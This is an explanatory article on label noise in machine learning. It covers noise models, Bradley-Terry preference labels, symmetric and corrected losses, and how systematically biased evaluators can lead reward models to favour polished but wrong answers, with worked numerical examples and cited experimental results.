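# Noise-robust training methods and the errors of human evaluators

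## What do "noise" and "robust" mean when labels are wrong?

Label noise means errors in the labels from which a machine-learning model learns. In supervised classification, a model is given examples, each an input with a label attached (a photograph with the word "truck", an answer to a question with the mark "right"), and learns a rule for labelling new inputs. The labels come from people or programs. Frénay and Kabán (2014), in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, list the usual causes of errors: labellers lack information, experts make mistakes or disagree because the question is partly a matter of opinion, and data entry adds more mistakes, at an estimated rate of around five percent in real databases. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, trace the study of label noise to a 1966 analysis by the statistician Peter Lachenbruch.

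More recently, wrong labels have also become a problem in training AI models on human judgement. Developers ask people which of a language model's answers are good and train it on those judgements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a labeller may prefer a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that annotators' inconsistencies lean towards permissive judgements of harm. Whether methods designed for random errors also cope with errors that lean one way depends on what "noise" and "robust" mean.

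### Two labels and the best possible rule

Every example has an intended label, which training should teach, and a recorded label, which the evaluator gave. The literature also calls the intended label the clean or true label. Training uses only the recorded labels, but the people who rely on the learned rule care about the intended ones.

An input does not always determine its intended label. For example, a blurred photograph could show either a truck or a car. Let p(x) be the probability that the intended label at input x is "right". The Bayes classifier answers "right" wherever p(x) is at least one half and "wrong" everywhere else, and no rule errs less often. In a simulation by Cannings and colleagues, two clouds of points overlap, and even the Bayes classifier mislabels 7.0% of the points. A rule's excess risk is its error rate minus the Bayes classifier's, so a rule that mislabels 9%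 of the same points has an excess risk of two percentage points. Statisticians call a method consistent if its excess risk shrinks to zero as the data grow.

In this literature, noise means any difference between recorded and intended labels, including a perfectly regular one, although the everyday word suggests randomness. A method is robust to a kind of noise if a classifier it trains on the recorded labels predicts the intended labels as well, or nearly as well, as one it trains on the intended labels. Robustness is always to a particular kind of noise, because every guarantee depends on a noise model, an assumption about how recorded labels come to differ from intended ones.

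### Noise models, from narrow to wide

Under symmetric noise, every label has the same probability of being wrong, whatever the input or the class. Angluin and Laird (1988) studied the two-class case in *Learning From Noisy Examples*. Their example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from inspections that sometimes go wrong. An inspector might overlook a stash, or blame an ordinary traveller for contraband that someone else hid in the luggage. The model assumes that each mistake happens independently with a fixed probability e. This probability must be below one half, because at one half the labels carry no information, and above it they fit the opposite of the true rule better than the true rule.

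Learning still works because the true rule disagrees with the recorded labels less often than any other rule. Suppose a candidate rule differs from the true rule on a fraction d of the inputs. It disagrees with a recorded label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or when the rule is right and the label wrong, so its disagreement rate is d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e = e + d(1 − 2e). This rate is lowest, at e, for the true rule, which has d = 0. With enough examples to tell the rates apart, a learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements will find the true rule or one close to it.

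Learning from noisier labels therefore takes more examples. When e is 20%, the true rule disagrees with 20% of the labels, and a rule that is wrong on a tenth of the inputs disagrees with 26%. When e is 45%, the figures are 45% and 46%. In Angluin and Laird's analysis, the number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)², so the learner needs about 36 times as many when e is 45% as when it is 20%.

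Under class-conditional noise, the chance of error depends on the true class but not on the particular input. A transition matrix describes this noise. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of true class i receives the label j. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) sets out the usual forms. For symmetric noise at rate ε among K classes, each diagonal entry is 1 − ε and every other entry is ε/(K − 1). With asymmetric noise, labellers might mark some trucks as "automobile" because they misread low-resolution images. If a grader accepts every right answer and three in ten wrong ones, the matrix rows are (1, 0) for right answers and (0.3, 0.7) for wrong answers.

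With input-dependent noise, each input has its own transition matrix and its own local error rate, the probability that the recorded label is wrong at that input. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that the narrower models assume all examples of a class share the same pattern of corruption. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) give a counterexample, a person who makes more mistakes on handwritten digits that are easy to confuse. Most authors call this noise "instance-dependent", a term Menon and colleagues reserve for errors that depend on the input but not the class. Frénay and Kabán call symmetric noise "completely at random", class-conditional noise "at random" and input-dependent noise "not at random".

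Arbitrary errors follow no fixed probabilities. Leslie Valiant's 1985 malicious error model comes close to this extreme. As Angluin and Laird describe it, with some probability an adversary chooses both the example and its label, and the learning method has to succeed even against the most damaging choices. Learning methods can tolerate only a small rate of such errors.

### Preference labels

People who evaluate AI answers often compare two answers to the same prompt and record which they prefer, which produces a preference label. This is still a binary label, but its input is the prompt together with both answers. The intended label names the answer that is actually better by the standard the developers have in mind.

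To learn from such labels, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a numerical reward r and supposes that the evaluator prefers answer a to answer b with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

Equal rewards give one half, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

A reward model is a neural network that produces r from a prompt and an answer. It is trained to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the recorded choice, as set out in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026). If the network scores the preferred answer 2 points above the other, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the preferred answer 2 points below, the loss is 2.13, and the next training step pushes the preferred answer's score up and the other one down. *From Approximation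 to Emergence* (2026) calls this logistic regression on reward differences. Adding ten points to every answer to a prompt changes none of the probabilities, so a score has meaning only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Developers then train another model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, the probability depends only on the difference between two rewards, and pairs are independent, with no effects from particular annotators. The guide notes that these assumptions often fail in practice.

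Bradley-Terry can also serve as a noise model, as it does in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). In the paper's experiment, a 70-billion-parameter reward model stands in for human judgement, and the intended label is the answer it scores higher. Drawing labels at random from the Bradley-Terry formula made 33.6% of 300,000 labels differ from the intended ones. The researchers trained much smaller reward models on these labels and optimised answers against those models. With clean labels, the best true reward they could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Noisy labels gave the same trend with a slightly looser fit (an R² of 0.951 against 0.992 for the smallest model). The errors were mild, because under this model they concentrate on nearly tied pairs and the chance of error never exceeds one half.

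### Right more often than wrong, at every input

If the recorded label at every input is more likely to be right than wrong, the best rule for predicting the recorded labels is also the best rule for predicting the intended ones. A learner with unlimited data and a free choice of rules can then ignore the noise.

For two classes the arithmetic takes one line. Let e(x) be the local error rate at input x, the same whichever class is the true one, and let q(x) be the probability that the recorded label is "right". Then

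q(x) − ½ = (1 − 2e(x)) · (p(x) − ½).

When e(x) is below one half, the factor 1 − 2e(x) is positive, so p(x) and q(x) lie on the same side of one half and the two Bayes classifiers agree at x, although the noise shrinks the margin. When e(x) is above one half, the factor is negative, and the best classifier for the recorded labels gives the wrong answer at x.

Menon and colleagues prove this and also bound the effect of imperfect learning. If the local error rate never exceeds m, where m is below one half, a classifier's excess risk on the intended labels is at most 1/(1 − 2m) times its excess risk on the recorded ones. This multiplier is 1.67 when m is 20% and 10 when m is 45%. In an experiment on images of handwritten sixes and sevens, they flipped about 30% of the training labels. The images that were easiest to confuse were the most likely to have their labels flipped, but no image had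 more than a 50% chance. Two simple classifiers trained on these labels still labelled 94% and 96% of the clean test images correctly.

The condition needs a proviso where errors depend on the class as well as on the input. Take an answer that leaves real doubt, with a 60% probability of being right, and an evaluator who rejects truly right answers of this sort 30% of the time and never passes a wrong one. The recorded label is wrong only 18% of the time. Yet the probability of a "right" mark is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, and the best rule for the recorded labels now says "wrong". Cannings and colleagues give the exact condition. Write e₁ for the chance of error when the true label is "right" and e₀ for the chance when it is "wrong", with e₀ + e₁ below 1. The two Bayes classifiers agree at x when

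(e₁ − e₀) / ((2p(x) − 1)(1 − e₀ − e₁)) < 1.

The requirement is strictest where p(x) is close to one half. Where the input determines the intended label, so that p(x) is 0 or 1, the recorded label only has to be right more often than wrong.

With more than two classes, the best classifier can stay the same when most labels are wrong. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove in *Label Noise* that, if each input has only one correct class, label errors leave the best classifier unchanged exactly when the correct class is more likely to be recorded than any other class at every input. With ten classes and errors spread evenly among the wrong ones, this condition can hold with nearly 90% of the labels wrong.

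An average label error rate below one half does not guarantee that a learner will find the true rule. Angluin and Laird give an example with two inputs, a and b, both of which belong to the positive class. Input a appears 10% of the time and is mislabelled with probability 60%, while input b appears 90% of the time and is mislabelled with probability 48%. The average error rate is 49.2%, so the true rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A rule that gets a wrong and b right disagrees with only 47.2%, so a learner that minimises disagreement picks the wrong rule.

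### Two evaluators with 200 errors each

In a hypothetical case, a language model gives 1,000 answers, 500 in a plain style and 500 in a polished one. Of the plain answers, 250 are right and 250 wrong; of the polished ones, 300 are right and 200 wrong. An evaluator marks each answer "right" or "wrong", and a learner trains on the marks. The learner's input includes both whether an answer is polished and whether it is correct, so the learner can represent the intended rule. Only the marks indicate which feature it should follow.

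Evaluator R errs at random on 20% of everything. Evaluator B is always right on plain answers and marks every polished answer right.

| Group | Answers | R marks right (expected) | B marks right | R's local error rate | B's local error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, right | 250 | 200 | 250 | 20% | 0% |
| Plain, wrong | 250 | 50 | 0 | 20% | 0% |
| Polished, right | 300 | 240 | 300 | 20% | 0% |
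| Polished, wrong | 200 | 40 | 200 | 20% | 100% |

R makes about 200 errors and B makes exactly 200. Anyone who checked a random sample of marks against the truth would estimate that both evaluators are about 80% accurate.

Plain training looks for the rule that best fits the marks and makes no allowance for error. Under R it recovers the truth, because the rule "pass the correct answers" disagrees with 20% of R's marks and the rule "pass anything correct or polished" disagrees with 32%. More data make this gap clearer. Experiments with random corruption support this. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that reward models built on an eight-billion-parameter language model stayed close to their clean-label performance with 25% of the training labels corrupted at random. They scored 0.804 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher. Trained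 on entirely random labels, they scored 0.532, about the same as guessing.

The rule "pass anything correct or polished" matches all of B's marks, while the true rule disagrees with 20% of them. Plain training therefore learns to pass all 200 polished wrong answers, an excess risk of 20 percentage points, and more data from B only reinforces that rule. Repeated marking reduces R's errors but not B's. If R marks every answer five times with independent errors and the majority decides, the error rate falls from 20% to about 6%, and with eleven marks to about 1%. B would mark a polished wrong answer "right" all eleven times. Errors that go the same way on a recognisable kind of input, so that more labels do not average them out, are called systematic bias.

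A transition matrix for B would hide the fact that all of B's errors fall on polished wrong answers. B passes all 550 right answers and 200 of the 450 wrong ones, or 44%, so the rows are (1, 0) and (0.44, 0.56). In each row the true class is the most likely recorded label, so standard training looks safe if the noise is assumed to depend only on the true class. But the 44% is an average over 250 plain wrong answers, none of which B passes, and 200 polished ones, all of which it passes.

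The same failure can occur with preference labels. Suppose an evaluator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, with a reward of 2 points for correctness and 3 for polish. This evaluator picks a right answer over an equally polished wrong one 88% of the time, but picks a polished wrong answer over a plain right one 73% of the time. A reward model can fit these labels perfectly, so we can't tell from the fit that the points for polish are a mistake.

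Robust methods may still help under R, because the result that plain training recovers the truth there assumes unlimited data. A real data set may hold only one or two marks for each of thousands of kinds of answer. Where there is a single mark, it is wrong one time in five under R.

Robustness also depends on the choice of model. Menon and colleagues note that their result assumes a free choice among all possible rules and may fail when that choice is restricted. Cannings and colleagues show that a method can fail even when its model can express the best rule. In their simulation with the two overlapping clouds, one class is nine times as common as the other and 30% of the training labels flip at random. Classifiers that go by the nearest training points, and support vector machines, which look for a wide gap between the classes, approach the Bayes classifier as the data grow. Linear discriminant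 analysis does not, although it fits a straight line and the best boundary here is straight. It places the line by assuming that each class forms one bell-shaped cloud, which is no longer true once the flipped labels mix the clouds.

Large neural networks can also memorise individual wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues prove that simply minimising errors on the recorded labels is close to the best that any method can guarantee from those labels alone. But when they trained an image network end to end, its accuracy fell steadily as the noise rose. When they instead kept a pretrained network fixed and fitted only a linear classifier to its features, accuracy hardly changed. This classifier reached 95.71% accuracy on a set of photographs in ten classes where 40.21% of the human labels were wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that reward models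 also memorise wrong labels, and that existing remedies mostly assume class-conditional noise, although errors in preference data typically depend on the input.

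## When does a symmetric loss ignore wrong labels?

If the recorded label is right more often than wrong at every input, a learner with unlimited data and a free choice of rules can ignore the errors. Real learners, however, search a restricted family of rules for the one with the lowest risk, which is the average value of a loss function that scores each prediction against its recorded label. Under symmetric noise, the choice of loss function can determine whether they find a good rule or a useless one.

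### Four examples that defeat logistic regression

For two classes, write the label as y = +1 or y = −1, and let the sign of the model's score v be its answer. The margin, yv, is positive when the answer matches the label. Many standard losses are convex potentials, meaning convex functions of the margin that never increase, slope downwards at a margin of zero and approach zero as the margin grows. Logistic regression uses the convex potential log(1 + exp(−yv)). The Bradley-Terry loss for reward models has the same form, with the reward difference as the score.

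Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that every convex potential loss can fail under symmetric noise. They were studying boosting, which combines the weighted votes of many simple classifiers. Their data set has four examples, each consisting of two numbers and all with the intended label +1. One example lies at (1, 0), two lie at (γ, −γ) and one lies at (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small positive number. A linear rule that uses only the first number labels all four correctly. Yet for every convex potential and every flip rate between zero and one half, there is a γ for which the linear rule with the lowest risk mislabels both examples at (γ, −γ), half the data, and so is no more accurate than random guessing.

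Logistic regression with γ = 0.01 and 20% of labels flipped shows how this happens. The score is w₁ times the first number plus w₂ times the second.

On clean labels, w₁ could grow without limit, making the model nearly certain about all four examples. With flips, the best score for an example labeled +1 80% of the time is log 4, or 1.39, so the example at (1, 0) keeps w₁ near that value. The other three examples then score only about 0.014. Their loss is still high, and only raising w₂ can reduce it. This raises the score at (0.01, 0.05) five times as fast as it lowers the score of each example at (0.01, −0.01), so the total loss falls. The minimum lies at about w₁ = 1.44 and w₂ = 13.7, where the model gives the two examples at (0.01, −0.01) a score of −0.12 and misclassifies them.

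Long and Servedio also proved that neither stopping the training early nor limiting the total size of the weights prevents the failure. But the failure depends on the linear rules. A learner free to choose any scores could give every example the same modest confidence, whereas a linear rule has to accept either many errors with small losses or a few with large losses. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, also attribute the failure to the linear model class rather than the loss.

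*Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) therefore describes two ways to avoid this problem. The first is to allow a much richer family of rules. If any rule is allowed, symmetric noise does no harm to a classification-calibrated loss, meaning one whose minimiser then picks the most probable label. However, a richer family needs more data. The second is to keep the family and change the loss.

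### The symmetry condition

Let L(f, i) be the loss of a prediction f when the label is i. With k classes, the loss is symmetric if

L(f, 1) + L(f, 2) + … + L(f, k) = C

for every prediction f, where C is a fixed number. The word "symmetric" here describes the loss and has nothing to do with symmetric noise, although the two belong together in the main theorem.

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, give a proof that takes a few lines. Let R(f) be the risk on the intended labels, and let each label be wrong with probability ε, with the errors spread evenly over the other k − 1 classes. The recorded label is the intended one with probability 1 − ε, which contributes (1 − ε)R(f). Each wrong label appears with probability ε/(k − 1), and by the symmetry condition the losses on all the wrong labels add up to C minus the loss on the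 intended one. The risk on the recorded labels is therefore

(1 − ε)R(f) + (ε/(k − 1))(C − R(f)) = εC/(k − 1) + (1 − εk/(k − 1))R(f).

The first term on the right is the same for every rule, and the factor in front of R(f) is positive when ε is below (k − 1)/k. The rule with the lowest risk on the recorded labels therefore also has the lowest risk on the intended ones. The limit on ε is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99% for a hundred.

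The proof holds for any data and any family of rules, and the learner need not know ε. Angluin and Laird's formula for disagreement, e + d(1 − 2e), is the two-class case for the loss that is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. That loss is symmetric, but it gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so practical methods need smoother symmetric losses.

Noise still hurts learning when data are limited. Ghosh and colleagues show that it multiplies the bound on the estimation error by 1/(1 − εk/(k − 1)). With ten classes, this factor is 3 at 60% noise and 9 at 80%.

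A robust loss may still be a poor one, because the guarantee only compares a method trained on noisy labels with the same method trained on clean ones. Van Rooyen and colleagues point out that a loss of zero everywhere is perfectly robust, but a model can't learn anything from it.

### Mean absolute error and the unhinged loss

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural-network classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. It is not symmetric, because its sum over the possible labels depends on the prediction. With three classes, the losses sum to 3.3 for an even prediction (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and 9.2 for a confident one (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). Random label errors therefore add a term to the risk that pushes the model away from confident predictions, including correct ones.

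Mean absolute error is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the recorded label and 0 elsewhere. It equals 2 − 2p, where p is the probability given to the recorded label. Adding up the loss for each of the k possible labels always gives 2k − 2, so the loss is symmetric.

Ghosh and colleagues trained networks with cross-entropy and with mean absolute error on labels they had corrupted at random. On images of handwritten digits with 60% of the labels wrong, cross-entropy reached 58.9% accuracy on clean test images and mean absolute error reached 98.0%. Both had scored above 99% without noise. On a harder task, classifying small photographs into ten classes, the same noise rate reduced accuracy from 78.1% to 53.3% with mean absolute error, and to 30.8% with cross-entropy. The theorem predicts no drop for mean absolute error, but it assumes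 unlimited data and an exact minimiser of the loss. Neither assumption holds for a network trained by gradient descent on 50,000 photographs.

For two classes, there is also a convex symmetric loss, and it is unique up to scaling and shifting. If the losses for the labels +1 and −1 sum to a constant, each is the constant minus the other. If both are convex, both are therefore also concave, so they must be straight lines. Van Rooyen and colleagues named this loss, 1 − yv, the unhinged loss because it is the hinge loss of support vector machines without the bend that stops it from going below zero. It falls without limit as the margin yv grows, so it is not a convex potential and Long and Servedio's theorem does not cover it.

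For a linear rule whose weight vector has limited length, the unhinged loss is lowest when the weights point along the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. In the four-example data set, that sum is (1 + 3γ, 3γ), which gives all four examples a positive score. Flipping 20% of the labels shrinks the expected sum to 60% of its length without changing its direction, so the noise does not change the classifier.

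The same paper proves that a strong enough penalty on the squared size of the weights makes other convex potentials behave like the unhinged loss. This is consistent with Long and Servedio's finding that a limit on the weights fails, because they fix the limit first and then choose data for which it fails.

### Error rates that vary

Symmetric noise is the easiest case. When the local error rate e(x) varies from input to input, the same algebra for two classes gives

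risk on recorded labels = average of (1 − 2e(x)) · L(f(x), y) + a constant,

where y is the intended label. Each input now carries a weight. An input with clean labels counts fully, one with a 40% error rate counts for a fifth as much, and one with a rate above 50% has a negative weight.

If some rule in the family has zero loss on every intended label, positive weights do not change which rules minimize the total loss, because zero is still the lowest possible total. Ghosh and colleagues need this extra condition for input-dependent noise. They also need the local error rate to stay below (k − 1)/k everywhere and the errors at each input to spread evenly over the wrong classes.

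If the best rule has a risk ρ above zero, the rule learned from noisy labels can do worse than it, because the weights influence which inputs the learned rule gets wrong. Its risk on the intended labels is at most ρ/(1 − k·m/(k − 1)), where m is the highest local error rate. With two classes (k = 2), a best possible risk of 5% and a highest local error rate of 40%, the bound is 25%.

Under class-conditional noise, the guarantee needs three further conditions. Some rule must again have zero risk. The loss on any single label must lie between 0 and C/(k − 1), as it does for mean absolute error. The true class must also be more likely than any other class in each row of the transition matrix. Ghosh and colleagues concede that the zero-risk condition is restrictive, and they rely on experiments instead. With randomly generated class-conditional errors on the handwritten digits, mean absolute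 error reached 97.1% accuracy and cross-entropy 57.8%.

### Why symmetric losses underfit

A network trained with mean absolute error can learn very little, even when every label is correct. Ou and Zhang (2023), in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, trained networks with clean labels on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. Networks trained with cross-entropy fitted 99.97% of the training images and classified 71.0% of the test images correctly, while those trained with mean absolute error fitted only 10.3% of the training images.

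Mean absolute error can learn poorly with many classes because each example moves the network very little at the start of training. Under cross-entropy, the push from an example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the recorded label. Under mean absolute error, it is proportional to p(1 − p). An untrained network with a hundred classes gives each label a probability of about 0.01, so the push is about 0.99 under cross-entropy and 0.0099 under mean absolute error. With ten classes the gap is only tenfold, and mean absolute error learns well. The small push at low p helps later in training, when wrong labels typically have a low p and so barely affect the network, but at the start the correct labels have a low p too.

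Generalised cross-entropy, which Zhilu Zhang and Mert Sabuncu proposed in 2018, is a compromise between the two:

(1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1.

Generalized cross-entropy matches mean absolute error up to a constant factor at q = 1 and becomes cross-entropy as q approaches 0. Its gradient on the labeled class's logit has size p^q(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that class. For q = 0.5 and p = 0.01, this is about 0.1, ten times as large as at q = 1. But for q below 1 the loss is no longer symmetric, so the exact guarantee no longer holds.

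Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, found a way to keep it. They subtract from any loss its average over all the labels:

L(f, y) − (1/k)(L(f, 1) + … + L(f, k)).

Subtracting a loss's average over all labels makes it sum to zero over the labels, so the result is always symmetric. Applied to cross-entropy, this gives a multi-class version of the unhinged loss, which is the average of the network's scores minus the score of the recorded class. Its slope is the same at every prediction, so learning does not stall at the start. Applied to generalised cross-entropy, it gives a loss called SGCE that lies between the unhinged loss and mean absolute error. A second new loss, α-MAE, mixes those two in proportions set by the parameter α. Since the unhinged part can fall without limit, the researchers rescale the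 vector of scores to a fixed length before computing it.

The table gives their test accuracies on CIFAR-100, in percent. In the last column, labels flip towards similar classes, which is class-conditional noise.

| Loss | Clean labels | 40% symmetric noise | 40% class-conditional noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.3 | 47.8 | 45.5 |
| Mean absolute error | 16.7 | 7.3 | 5.6 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 61.4 | 56.4 | 40.2 |
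| SGCE | 74.6 | 63.5 | 41.1 |
| α-MAE | 74.0 | 65.9 | 42.0 |

The new losses fixed the underfitting and did much better than cross-entropy under symmetric noise, but cross-entropy did better under 40% class-conditional noise. α-MAE performed best among the robust losses compared on photographs with real human labelling errors.

That last result depends on the learning-rate schedule. When Lemire Paquin and colleagues kept the learning rate constant until the last 5% of training, instead of lowering it gradually throughout, α-MAE reached 65.0% under the same class-conditional noise and cross-entropy reached 49.1%. Ou and Zhang had already made robust losses vulnerable to noise, and made cross-entropy look robust, by changing only the schedule. The theorems describe the rule with the lowest risk, but gradient descent may reach a different one.

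### Symmetric losses for preference labels

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, apply the idea to pairs of answers. They set y = +1 if the first answer is better and y = −1 if the second is. The score is the reward difference g = r(a₁) − r(a₂), and the loss is ℓ(yg). For two classes, the symmetry condition becomes

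ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K

for every number z, where K is a constant. The usual logistic loss does not satisfy it. The sigmoid loss 1/(1 + exp(z)) does, and so does the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as z goes from −1 to 1 and is flat elsewhere.

SymPO is a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. DPO defines an answer's reward as a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the new model and its probability under the original one. DPO fits these rewards to the preference labels with the logistic loss, and SymPO uses a symmetric loss instead.

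A symmetric loss can recover the order of the rewards but not their size. The order is enough to guarantee improvement. If a reward ranks all answers as the true reward does, the model optimised for it provably has a higher average true reward than the original model. The proof assumes unlimited data that cover every pair of answers.

The paper's noise model has two error rates, both of which must be below one half. The evaluator wrongly picks the second answer with probability εp when the first is better, and wrongly picks the first with probability εn when the second is better. The paper argues that unequal rates are no harder than equal ones. Swapping the two answers reverses both the sign of g and the label, so the loss stays the same and half of the pairs can be swapped at random without changing the risk. If the first answer is better in a fraction π of the pairs, then after the swaps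 both labels have an average error rate of πεp + (1 − π)εn. In the paper's example, π is 0.8, εp is 0 and εn is 0.5, so the common rate is 10%.

In a first test, the researchers paired images of handwritten digits and used the digit as the reward. They drew 10,000 training labels from the Bradley-Terry formula and then flipped up to 40% of them at random. With 40% flipped, a reward model trained with the logistic loss ranked 58.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 70.8% for the ramp loss, 68.8% for the sigmoid loss and 61.6% for the unhinged loss. Without any flips, the unhinged loss reached only 77.7%, compared with 89.8% for the logistic loss.

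The second test trained a language model with three billion parameters on two public sets of preference labels, Anthropic HH and UltraFeedback. The researchers again flipped labels at random. GPT-4o-mini then judged how often the trained model's answer was more helpful than a reference answer. The table shows these win rates in percent, averaged over ten runs. ROPO is an earlier robust method whose loss mixes the logistic and sigmoid losses.

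| Method | HH, no flips | HH, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| ROPO | 86.3 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| SymPO, ramp | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| SymPO, sigmoid | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

The gains are much smaller than on the digits. On UltraFeedback, the sigmoid loss beat DPO by 5.2 points with 40% of the labels flipped, but it was already 3 points ahead with none flipped. DPO lost only about five points on either set at that flip rate. Two other baselines, cDPO and rDPO, which adjust the logistic loss for a known flip rate, did about as well as DPO or slightly worse. GPT-4 produced the UltraFeedback labels, and the judge is a model from the same developer, so a bias that both share would not lower the win rate.

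In both tests, the researchers added errors only by flipping labels at random, with the same probability for every pair. They acknowledge that their analysis assumes noise that does not depend on the input, and that real annotators err more often when two answers are similar.

### An annotator who favours one author

The paper motivates its noise model with an annotator who systematically prefers text from GPT-4 to text from an older model, regardless of quality. Its extreme case, εp = 0 and εn = 1, is outside the range the theorem allows.

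A short calculation, which Nishimori and colleagues do not make, shows what a symmetric loss does with such an annotator. It uses only their noise model and the condition ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K. Let η be the probability that the first answer of a pair is the better one. On the intended labels, the risk is the average of (2η − 1)ℓ(g), plus a constant. To minimise it, the model gives the first answer the higher reward wherever η is above one half. On the recorded labels, writing E for the average over pairs, the risk is

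(1 − εp − εn) · E[(2η − 1)ℓ(g)] + (εn − εp) · E[ℓ(g)] + a constant.

The first term is the intended risk, scaled down. The second term is harmless only if it is constant, which it is when the order of presentation is random. Each pair then appears equally often in each order, so ℓ(g) and ℓ(−g) average to K/2 whatever the rewards are, and the paper's conclusion holds. A common habit among annotators is to pick whichever answer comes first, which makes εp and εn unequal, but random order with a symmetric loss removes the effect of this habit.

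Suppose the GPT-4 answer always comes first. The annotator always picks it when it is better, but also picks it in 40% of the cases where the other answer is better, so εp = 0 and εn = 0.4. The total weight on ℓ(g) is 0.6(2η − 1) + 0.4 = 1.2η − 0.2, which is positive when η is above 1/6. The reward model therefore ranks the GPT-4 answer higher in every pair with η between 1/6 and 1/2, although the other answer is more likely to be better. At η = 0.3, for example, the annotator picks the GPT-4 answer 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58% of the time. The ranking is still correct when η is below 1/6 or above 1/2.

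The paper's equivalence between unequal and equal error rates thus holds only if the two texts in each pair are in random order, a condition its lemma omits. Swapping the texts in half of the pairs afterwards equalises the average error rate for the two labels, but every error still favours GPT-4's text.

If the order of the answers is random from the start, the two error rates don't reflect the annotator's taste. Suppose that GPT-4 wrote the better answer in 70% of the pairs and that the annotator always picks GPT-4's answer. That answer comes first half of the time, so εp and εn both equal 30%. These rates are symmetric and well within the guarantee, but the errors all fall on the pairs where GPT-4's answer is worse. A reward model that can recognise GPT-4's style will fit all the labels by ranking that style first, and a symmetric loss gives it no reason to do anything else.

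### Evaluators R and B with a symmetric loss

A symmetric loss does no better than plain training with marks from either of section 1's two evaluators. R errs at random on 20% of all answers, so every answer has the weight 1 − 2e(x) = 0.6, and a learner with enough marks labels 100% of new answers correctly. B passes every polished wrong answer, so those answers have the weight −1. The learner then lowers its risk by mislabeling them and labels only 80% of new answers correctly.

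B would do the same damage by passing just over half of the polished wrong answers. If B passed 45% of them, their weight would be 0.1 and the learner would still reject them all. At 55%, the weight would be −0.1 and the learner would pass them all. B's marks would then be 89% accurate but produce a classifier that is 80% accurate, whereas R's marks are 80% accurate and produce a perfect classifier.

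Checking Ghosh and colleagues' conditions for class-conditional noise would not reveal the problem, because this case meets them all. B's transition matrix qualifies, some rule fits the intended labels perfectly, and mean absolute error stays within the required range. If B passed 44% of every kind of wrong answer, the intended rule would disagree with 200 marks and the rule that also passes polished answers would disagree with about 222, so training would find the intended rule. But the second rule fits B's actual marks perfectly, so training would find that one instead.

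## What do loss correction and label smoothing need to know about the errors?

A symmetric loss works without any knowledge of the error rates. Loss correction requires knowing how often each true class receives each label. A developer can use these rates to adjust the training loss so that training on noisy labels has, on average, the same effect as training on clean ones. Label smoothing softens every label by the same amount, so it needs only a rough estimate of the share of wrong labels.

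### Backward correction

Suppose that an evaluator rejects right answers with probability e₁ and passes wrong answers with probability e₀, whatever the answer looks like. This is class-conditional noise. For any prediction, let L₁ be the loss if the label is "right" and L₀ the loss if the label is "wrong". As Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues showed in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), the following losses undo the errors on average:

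- for a "right" mark, ((1 − e₀)L₁ − e₁L₀) / (1 − e₀ − e₁)
- for a "wrong" mark, ((1 − e₁)L₀ − e₀L₁) / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

To check this, take a right answer. It gets a "right" mark with probability 1 − e₁ and a "wrong" mark with probability e₁, so its average corrected loss is

[(1 − e₁)(1 − e₀)L₁ − (1 − e₁)e₁L₀ + e₁(1 − e₁)L₀ − e₁e₀L₁] / (1 − e₀ − e₁).

The two L₀ terms cancel. The L₁ terms add up to (1 − e₀ − e₁)L₁, so the average is L₁, the loss that a clean label would give. The same steps give L₀ for a wrong answer, so the corrected loss is an unbiased estimate of the clean-label loss.

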